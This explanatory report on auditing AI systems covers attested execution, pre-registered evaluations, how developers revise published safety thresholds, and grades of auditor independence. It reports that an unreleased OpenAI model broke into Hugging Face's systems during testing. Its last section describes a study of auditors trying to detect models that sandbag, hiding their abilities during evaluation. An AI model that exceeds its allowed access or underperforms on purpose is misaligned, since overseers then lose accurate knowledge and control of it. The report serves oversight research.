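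A company could also test one version and deploy another. Attested execution lets outsiders detect this. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into a processor. The processor runs the program in an enclave, a protected area of memory that even the computer's owner cannot read. It hashes the software it loads and signs the hashes, and an outsider compares them with the registered ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) explain in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that a log watched by outsiders protects a record from tampering after the commitment, while attested execution also prevents someone from fabricating it beforehand.

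Attesting the test is not enough, since the switch could come afterwards. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes that a funding agency publicly log the hashes of its approved model, scoring rubric and prompt when it adopts its policy. An independent verifier then checks the machine against those hashes before it evaluates applications. With the same arrangement, the stroke patient's denial could come with proof that version 3.1 produced it, but not that the denial was correct. Ghanem and Al-Bander make the general point that "integrity is not coverage". They give the example of a web page whose download stopped at a size limit, so that its hash is valid but covers only the part that was downloaded.

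Finally, the insurer could run the test privately before registering. Having an independent party hold the test cases prevents this, provided the insurer commits to its system before it sees them. Luck and colleagues showed that a model could score over 99% on test data its maker had already seen and below 30% on fresh cases of the same kind. The independent party therefore has to replace used cases.

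Who runs the test also matters. *First Proof* (2026) set AI systems ten research-level mathematics questions and posted encrypted answers before their planned release date. This showed that the answers came first, but anyone could try the questions with their own AI, and Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that nobody could independently check whether people had helped. For the second round, the organisers ran the systems themselves.

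The insurer can still estimate its agent's error rate before choosing a limit, using years of its own treatment requests. No cryptographic method can prevent this, so the only real protection is for someone else to set the limit, as Levy and Perl propose.

### A worked design: the Discovery Certification Protocol

Ning and colleagues combined several of these remedies in the Discovery Certification Protocol, which they built to audit AI research agents, not safety decisions. It tests whether an agent's experiments contributed to its result, or whether a fresh copy of the agent could have reached the same score without them.

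The registration fixes the task, model, tools, spending limits, stopping rule and statistical analysis before the agent starts. The agent's final output is frozen before anyone sees its score on a sealed test, and it must beat a baseline by a registered margin. The auditors then give fresh agents the same starting information without the first agent's experimental results. If any of them matches the first agent's score, the claim fails. In four of the main audits, all 96 fresh attempts failed to match it. By the same arithmetic as in the insurer's 149-case test, the chance that a new attempt succeeds is below 4.7%, with 99% confidence. An optional further stage compares agents that receive truthful feedback with agents that receive none.

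Two of the audits divided an error budget of 5% among seven statistical checks. An audit uses its allocation as soon as it starts, and every attempt stays in a ledger, including timeouts and crashes. When a protected file changed during one audit, Ning and colleagues reported the affected part as inconclusive. In another, they amended the rule for timeouts, logged the amendment and reported that the verdict was the same under both versions.

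The insurer could adopt the registration, error budget, ledger and sealed test. It would not need the comparison with fresh agents, because it is not claiming a discovery. One audit of 419 model sessions cost $54.27 and another of 504 cost $61.13, but those figures cover only the use of the models. The insurer would also have to pay doctors to judge hundreds of requests.

The protocol also calls for an independent authority to approve the registration, hold the sealed test and secure the records in advance, but no such authority took part in the published audits. Ning and colleagues collected and checked the evidence themselves and issued no formal certificate. Their work therefore shows that the bookkeeping is feasible, but not that it would stop a company determined to cheat.

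### What attested evaluation costs

In 2025, attested evaluation was expensive and slow. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran three benchmarks on a small Llama model inside an enclave in Amazon's cloud and designed a public log for the results. Processing 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without it, and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU). The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU (the paper's figure of 21.7 leaves out the cost of the enclave) and about 100 times slower. Because the enclave's memory was limited, they had to use a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on a knowledge test where the uncompressed one scored 58.9%.

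Newer GPUs can run protected programs, which removes most of that penalty. In the prototypes *PAL\*M* (2026) and *EnclaveX* (2026), the attestation step takes about a second. Trask and colleagues tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on secret safety prompts that no model had processed before. They put the extra computing overhead below 5%, citing measurements from 2023. Legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

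The pilot also shows how much an outsider may still have to take on trust. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud service, and signed and verified the attestation report. Some of its code was proprietary, so the outside evaluator had to accept not being able to inspect all of it. The pilot was designed to keep the evaluator's prompts secret from Google and the model secret from the evaluator, so a regulator would still have to add a registered threshold.

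A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output would not require trusting the chip maker, but Schnabl and colleagues describe one earlier method as orders of magnitude slower. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) is aimed at commercial language-model services, but its published experiments each ran on a single GPU, and the largest models need many.

For the insurer, the biggest gap is that neither of the evaluations by Schnabl, Trask and their colleagues covered an agent that fetches records from outside systems, which is where the insurer's agent went wrong. Both gave prompts to a model and scored its answers. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose extending attestation to an agent's use of tools. Even then, if a hospital database returned an incomplete file, the agent would make a mistake and the attestation would still be valid.

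## How AI developers have kept and changed their published thresholds

The companies that build the most capable AI models have been publishing safety thresholds since 2023. The thresholds appear in safety frameworks, which are policies that state which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. Twelve developers have now published one. The thresholds mostly concern catastrophic risk, which Anthropic takes to mean harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. An insurer's agent could wrongly deny every stroke patient's claim without reaching any of these thresholds.

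The frameworks are still the largest public test of whether companies keep to limits they set in advance. Anyone can read them, researchers have archived successive versions, and models have started to reach the thresholds.

### Thresholds, tests and safeguards at three developers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four capability thresholds: two for help with making chemical or biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for automated research.

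The research threshold is the most precise. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, so that two years' progress takes one, and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, normal progress is ninefold a year, and doubled progress would be about 81-fold (9 × 9).

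At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development work, pursue ambitious security research, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. The test is the weakest part, because Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In the insurer's registration, that would leave most of the fields describing the test blank. The policy also lists recommendations for the whole industry separately from Anthropic's own plans, and Anthropic declines to commit to those recommendations unilaterally.

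OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) reproduce its cyberattack thresholds in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

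Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has been at version 3.1 since April 2026. Under version 3.0, a model reached the cyber threshold if it could help with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, whereas DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much harm would follow. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching DeepMind's threshold.

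Anthropic has no threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities. Version 2.2 of its policy described such capabilities but left the threshold and safeguards for later, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models' cyber skills, but the policy does not require it to add safeguards based on the results.

### When a model reached OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's Critical threshold first took effect in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It based this on internal evaluations and expert assessments. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

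OpenAI then paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company also made a new monitoring system, which requires roughly 20% more computing, mandatory for its most capable training runs. It had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what that model could do.

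On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards before release. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with protections that the company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened.

This threshold did some of what a registered threshold should do. OpenAI published it more than a year before testing Astra, so it cannot have written the threshold to fit the result. The company also had to spend time and money once Astra reached the threshold. But OpenAI itself decided whether Astra had crossed the threshold and whether the new safeguards were good enough, and it went from first warning to release in under four weeks. The threshold contains no number, so an outsider cannot compare a result with it as easily as with the insurer's 2%.

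OpenAI also announced during those four weeks that it was rewriting the framework, saying that most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the systems it was building. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the decision to Astra and the breach. No finished replacement seems to have appeared by early December.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model with Astra's abilities would have crossed no cyber threshold. Anthropic might still have acted, since the policy notes that it may pause development even when not required to. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Earlier that month it had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times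 report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). A voluntary pause can protect people as well as a required one, but a company that chose not to pause next time would not be breaking a commitment.

### Changes that developers did not announce

A developer can change its threshold after publishing it, and readers may not notice. To measure how often this happens, Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected 43 versions of the twelve developers' frameworks, including files that a developer had replaced without changing the version number. Seven developers had issued more than one numbered or dated version. Zhu coded 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

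A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, and rewording at the same strength is not. Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and sorted it into one of three groups:

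- **Announced.** Meta's changelog states that its measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partially announced.** Google DeepMind's research threshold used to give a twofold acceleration over 2020–2024 rates as an example. The next version dropped both the number and the dates, and DeepMind announced only that it had "sharpened" its definitions.
- **Silent.** In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not comply with its own safety procedures. In 2024, it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it lacked the next level of safeguards. Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account, which ran to 4,710 words.

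The strict measure counts both silent and partially announced changes as unidentified, and the lenient measure counts only silent ones. The eight of twelve pairs that came with an account contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partially announced. The strict rate is (118 + 134) / 392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118 / 392, or 30%. The other four pairs all belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision, so they have no rate.

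| Revision | Form of the account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |

By the strict measure, lists left 61% of changes unidentified across all eight pairs and prose left 70%, a difference that could be due to chance. Microsoft had the highest rate of unidentified changes by this measure, 86%, with a list of six items for 21 material changes.

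Developers weakened, removed or moved to another document 75% of the existing commitments that they changed materially. The share falls to about 48% if the 173 new commitments also count as changes. Zhu classed commitments that became stricter in one respect and looser in another as weakened, and excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75% to 70%.

By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings went unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often but describe weakenings more vaguely. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have added.

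The main limitation is that no human coded the documents independently of Zhu, who also designed the coding rules. Claude models assisted with the first round and carried out the reliability checks, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied. Two further Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but less closely on which ones the developer had announced, where their agreement scores were 0.59 and 0.60. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

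The lenient rate also depends on judgement. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate to 49%. By any of these measures, someone relying on a developer's own account would miss a great deal. Nobody has made the same measurement for other regulated standards, so it is hard to say whether AI developers are unusually bad at this.

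### How much the frameworks promise

A developer could disclose every change to its framework and still commit to little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs its own decisions. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

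The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, adapted their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores for a young industry are not surprising. Current practice among AI developers is a more telling benchmark, and a company that matched the best of the twelve developers on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and phrases like "may consider" qualify many important actions, such as pausing development. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for a company's own risk management than for holding it to account.

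The scores measure what developers wrote, which may differ from what they do. Scoring also involves judgement, and three of the six researchers had co-written the risk-management proposal that the criteria come from. The scores go out of date quickly. Anthropic earned its 34% before it rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Zhu observes that a score for a replaced policy measures a promise the developer no longer makes.

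### Why developers revise, and what they must disclose

Anthropic has given the fullest case for revising published thresholds. When it first promised to pause, rival developers' behaviour seemed less important. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy required the company to stop development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

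In Version 3.0, Anthropic gave up that unilateral commitment. It argues that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. It now promises to delay development on these grounds only if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

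Developers also learn that their tests don't work as they expected. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published the rewritten policy. In April it clarified the research threshold, because readers could have taken "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a further update to the threshold among the changes since the previous report.

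An earlier case looks similar to the insurer's switch from 2% to 4%. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and found that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. Unlike the insurer, Anthropic disclosed the missed deadline, explained that rushed tests are worse, and applied the longer interval only to later evaluations. Outsiders can dispute the change because the company made it public.

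That is the basis of Zhu's proposal, which is the best reply to the developers. Zhu accepts that frameworks will change, but proposes that developers list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, does most of this automatically. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest. Anthropic's long explanation of that revision did not mention that the company had stopped keeping a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Cyber operations had been on that list, judging by the wording the two passages share.

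Zhu checked one redline in full. It marked all five material changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1, while the accompanying prose omitted or only partly announced two of them. A redline does not show which edits matter or in which direction they move, so readers must still work that out. But listing changes would take developers little effort and leave them free to learn from experience. I find it hard to see a good argument against it, except for details that would compromise security.

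California and the European Union already regulate how developers revise their safety frameworks, as Zhu explains. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives a large developer that materially modifies its framework thirty days to publish the new version with a justification, but does not define "material modification". The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least once a year. For each update, they must add a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

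A developer can meet either duty with a general explanation, without listing the individual commitments. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law by, but there is no sign in them that it has helped so far. The AI Office could calculate the rate itself, because it receives every update.

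SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what would count as a violation. Such fines could make developers keep their promises or encourage them to promise less. Anthropic now handles its statutory duties in a separate compliance framework, whose changelog covers four versions. The company has withdrawn the first three from its portal, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

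These laws share the frameworks' focus on catastrophe. According to Anterola and colleagues, both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk in terms of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither definition was written to address decisions such as an insurer's refusal of a claim.

### Proposals for a common limit

If developers loosen their thresholds because competitors might not keep to theirs, a limit that applies to all of them would remove that reason. At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold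 or how to pass the first check, which would concern how well people can monitor a model.

OpenAI suggested perplexity as one of the measures. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. If a model gave every correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, and at one in two it would be 2. Perplexity is attractive because a developer can calculate it for any language model without deciding which dangerous tasks to test.

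However, perplexity would not work as the only measure. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, can make the model better at a task without making it much better at predicting text. A model could therefore become more dangerous while staying within the perplexity limit. OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other tests, which would have to detect such a model.

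Anterola and colleagues would base common limits for cyberattacks on expected harm, which they calculate for each type of attack as

*expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success*.

In an invented example, 1,000 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of causing $1 million of damage, give an expected annual harm of $10 million. If a model raised the number of attempts to 1,500 and the chance of success to 2%, it would add $20 million, for a total of $30 million. The total is then adjusted for how the developer releases the model. Restricted access lowers it, while publishing the model's weights can raise it, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

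This would put OpenAI's and DeepMind's differently worded thresholds on one scale and let an auditor challenge each input. But the inputs are very uncertain. One estimate of the annual global cost of cybercrime is $500 billion, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and Anterola and colleagues call their own values for success rates and release conditions illustrative. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

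A common limit also needs someone to enforce it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls for laws requiring risk assessments, testing, auditing, and evaluators working inside AI companies. He also wants limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

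## What makes an auditor of AI agents independent

A third-party audit of an AI system helps only if the auditor is independent of the organisation it judges. An independent auditor has no stake in what the audit concludes and does not rely on the auditee (the organisation or system under audit) in a way that would lead both to make the same mistakes. Accountants have long worried about the first condition. The second has become pressing because auditors now use AI agents too, and an auditor's agent may have the same weaknesses as the agent it checks.

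Independence is different from competence, access and honesty, though it is easily confused with them. A firm with no ties to the insurer might still have lacked the competence to test whether the agent retrieved the right documents. Finding faults also takes access. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses "auditability" for the features of a system that let someone assess it, such as traceable data and decisions. Without decision records, even a completely independent expert could not reconstruct the stroke patient's denial.

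Outsiders care about an auditor's independence largely because they can inspect it. They can read a contract to see who pays the auditor, but they can't tell from it whether the auditor would have reported an unwelcome result. That depends on the auditor's honesty, which means reporting what one has found. An auditor can be honest despite a conflict of interest, or lie without having one.

Aviation treats these as separate requirements. According to Davis and colleagues, certifying an aircraft's systems requires independent external auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and tests at the level of the faults they are meant to find, so a system-level fault needs a test of the whole system. Many so-called AI audits lack independent oversight, and the insurer's audit would also have failed the testing requirement.

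### The conflict of interest

The argument against letting the insurer hire its own auditor has four premises:

1. The insurer wants a favourable report, and it chooses and pays the firm that writes the report.
2. It can hire a different firm next year.
3. It controls which records, staff and test cases the firm sees.
4. Outsiders see only the report, so they cannot easily tell a lenient audit from a thorough one.

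If all four hold, a favourable report is weak evidence that the insurer's agent is sound, because the insurer could probably have obtained one either way. This can happen without anyone lying. A firm that wants its contract renewed may accept a narrow sample or soften its wording. Even if no firm does this, insurers will tend to keep the firms that happen to find the fewest problems.

The first premise describes ordinary practice, since the organization being audited pays for most outside audits of algorithms. Evidence also supports the third. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers of the most capable models usually grant access to confidential information through one-off contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published.

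The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. An auditor's approval is valuable only while people believe it, so a firm that keeps approving bad agents should eventually lose its reputation and its clients if the failures become known. But the insurer counts the stroke patient's denial as correct unless someone reviews it again, so the auditor's reputation could survive many such mistakes.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry in either direction. Disclosure is the weakest of these because it reveals an incentive without removing it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) goes further and recommends that the law require companies to fund evaluations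 without letting them choose the evaluator. An insurer, for example, would still pay for the evaluation but could no longer reward a lenient firm by renewing its contract.

An auditor appointed by a regulator may still have political or ideological loyalties, which the same paper describes as harder to identify and contain than financial ones. An in-house team may know the agent well and find faults early, but Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results.

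### Three scales instead of a yes or no

Professional codes mostly treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks, and they judge it by personal and financial ties. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading it from 0 to 3 on three scales, two of which concern technology.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Which AI components auditor and auditee share | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
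|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review themselves | The same model and version, prompts, tools, safeguards and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | The auditee, through a second team with the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, with a different version of the model | The agent's operator or its provider, who control the logs |
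| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud service, with a different model family, vendor and tools | The provider, but only by inventing a record before it enters an append-only log |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI model, and a separate route to the data | Someone who breaks the hardware behind attested execution |

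An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor runs the auditee's model and relies on the agent's account of events, the grades are 3, 0 and 0, so the audit gets 0 overall.

The firm that audited the insurer's agent gets 2 for control. Suppose the firm uses an AI agent to check denials, and the software company refuses to disclose which model the insurer's agent runs on. The firm then gets at most 1 for components, because an unknown overlap does not count as independence. If the firm works from the software company's ordinary logs, it also gets 1 for evidence, and 1 overall. A check that a person repeats by hand would get 3 for components, because the person shares no AI components with the insurer's agent.

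Evidence needs its own scale because an impartial, well-equipped auditor can still be working from false records. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* describes a test on sets of files reporting scientific results. Automatic checks flagged all 49 sets in which the files disagreed with one another or with the log, but none of the 25 in which the same false number appeared in the log, the results and the report.

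A genuine record can also mislead if it covers less than the reader thinks, as when a web page's download stops at a size limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to have a declared scope, which states whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what was left out and why. Without this, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part observed.

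For the stroke patient, a declared scope might state that the agent asked the hospital for all notes from the admission, received 40 of 52 documents, and lost the other 12 to a timeout. An auditor would then know to look for the missing physiotherapist's note. A high grade for evidence shows only that nobody tampered with the 40 documents, so the grades do not cover scope. They also do not cover the choice of what to test, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a high grade on a badly designed audit gives only "well-attested irrelevance".

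### When auditor and agent miss the same faults

Suppose an agent and its auditor each miss a share *p* of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a given fault with probability *p*². If they tend to miss the same faults, with correlation *r*, the probability rises to

*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

The added term is the covariance of the two misses. Each miss is a yes-or-no event with variance *p*(1 − *p*), and multiplying that by the correlation *r* gives the covariance. With *p* = 0.10, the share of faults that both the agent and the auditor miss is 1% when *r* is 0 and 10% when *r* is 1. When *r* is 1, the auditor catches none of the faults the agent missed.

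Hiring more auditors helps less than one might expect. If *n* auditors have the same correlation with one another, their average judgement is as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. As *n* grows, this number approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 no number of auditors is worth more than two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated AI judges are. Nine models from seven vendors judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel did no better than its best single member.

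Ghanem and Al-Bander work backwards from "roughly two" votes by setting 9 / (1 + 8*r*) equal to 2, which gives *r* = 0.44. That is close to Kohli's direct measurements of 0.39 on the sentence pairs and 0.44 on a second task, where the models chose the better of two answers. At *r* = 0.44, an agent and an auditor that each miss 10% of faults would together miss 4.9%, almost five times as many as if their errors were unrelated.

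Kohli's data also weaken the case for relying on a different vendor's model to make an auditor independent. Pairs of models from the same vendor, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, had a correlation of about 0.44, while pairs from different vendors averaged 0.39. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, at 0.60. Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumptions imply a much bigger benefit, with the correlation falling from about 0.68 at grade 1 to 0.43 at grade 2. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because Kohli's models judged sentences and answers rather than audit evidence and have since been replaced by newer ones, but using a different vendor still looks like a weak guarantee of independence.

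That makes the top grade of independence more important. An auditor can reach it by using fixed rules that anyone can rerun, such as a program that compares each invoice with its purchase order. Human judges also help, and Kohli estimates that ten of them are worth between four and six independent votes. But no reviewer is fully independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed together far more often than chance would predict.

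### Where 5.9% and 77.3% come from

To show how useful the grades might be, Ghanem and Al-Bander model an agent that matches a company's invoices against its orders and delivery receipts and logs anything suspicious. In one fault, the agent overlooks a duplicate invoice with altered payee details. In another, an operator rewrites the agent's log afterwards.

An internal audit team then rechecks the invoices with a second agent from the same model family, using ordinary logs. The model assumes that each agent misses 10% of faults, that 90% of those misses have a cause that affects both agents, and that the team reports 60% of what its agent finds. For 1,000 duplicate invoices, the calculation goes as follows:

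1. The company's agent misses 100.
2. A shared cause accounts for 90 of these, so the auditor's agent misses them too.
3. The other ten misses are the agent's own. The auditor's agent fails independently on such invoices, at a rate of only 1.1%, so it catches about 9.9 of the ten.
4. The team reports 60% of those 9.9, or 5.9.

The audit therefore finds 5.9% of the duplicates that the agent missed. The correlation formula gives the same result with *r* = 0.89. For the altered log, the figure is zero because an ordinary log keeps no record of the change.

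In the contrasting design, an outside firm uses other vendors' models and a fixed rule for matching invoices, and the company's agent runs in attested execution with an append-only log. The rule catches every duplicate and the log exposes every alteration, but the firm reports only 90% of what it finds, so 90% of each is reported. The paper's headline number for this design, 77.3%, is the design's worst result across all the kinds of fault in the model. It applies to faults that neither the rule nor the log can identify, where the firm depends on its AI models. Those models catch 85.9% of what the agent missed, and the firm reports 90% of that, which gives 77.3%.

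| Audit design | Grades for control, components and evidence | Duplicate invoice | Altered log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, append-only log | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 90% |
| Internal team, separately built tools, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 60% | 60% |
| Outside firm, separately built tools, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 90% | 90% |
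| Regulator's appointee, separately built tools, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 100% | 0% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated all these percentages from inputs they chose, so none is a measurement. Across the range of inputs they consider plausible, the 5.9% ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 77.3% falls to 45.8% if the outside firm's mix of AI models is no more independent than Kohli's panel. Their model also leaves out any checking the internal team does by hand, so the 5.9% is not a success rate for internal audit departments.

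The zeros are more reliable because they depend only on the assumption that someone who controls an ordinary log can rewrite it without leaving a trace, which is often true. A company that replaces its internal auditors with a regulator's appointee but keeps the same logs would still not learn about the altered one.

### Whether the lowest grade should decide

The argument for using the lowest grade is that one weakness is enough to produce an undeserved clean report, however high the other grades are. A captured auditor will sign a false report, an auditor with the agent's blind spots will miss what the agent missed, and falsified records can support any conclusion.

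The grades are ranks on separate scales, so a 2 for control need not equal a 2 for evidence. If a standards committee splits grade 1 for control into two levels, one for internal teams that report to the agent's managers and one for those that report to the board, every higher control grade moves up by one. An outside firm with a 2 for control and 3s on the other two scales now has 3s on all three. Its overall grade rises from 2 to 3, although its audit hasn't changed.

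Ghanem and Al-Bander accept this objection and defend the rule on narrower grounds. They compared taking the lowest of the three grades with alternatives across all 64 combinations of grades. Taking the lowest overstated an audit's worst-case performance in 27% of combinations, while averaging the grades overstated it in 92%. Multiplying them overstated it in 16%, but understated it more often. This is a good argument against averaging, but it cannot show that the scales match, because the comparison relies on the same assumed inputs as the percentages above.

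The rule also rejects some designs whose worst results in the model are better than those of designs it accepts. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest a minimum score of 2 on every scale for high-risk systems. The internal team with separately built tools fails because it scores 1 for control, yet its worst result is 51.6%, compared with 45.8% for an audit that scores 2 on every scale.

A zero means that an audit has no meaningful protection on one scale, and a regulator can recognise this without comparing the scales. It could therefore reasonably reject any audit with a zero. When all three grades are above zero, the regulator would do better to require all of them in the report and treat the lowest as a warning about where to look, at least until someone has measured how much protection each grade provides.

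### Testing auditors with planted faults

Independence grades don't show whether an auditor can find faults. The most direct way to test this is to plant faults in some systems, mix those systems with sound ones, and see whether the auditor can tell them apart without being told which is which.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed. The other three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours of work, the auditing team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three of the others. When the auditors could also retrain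 the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

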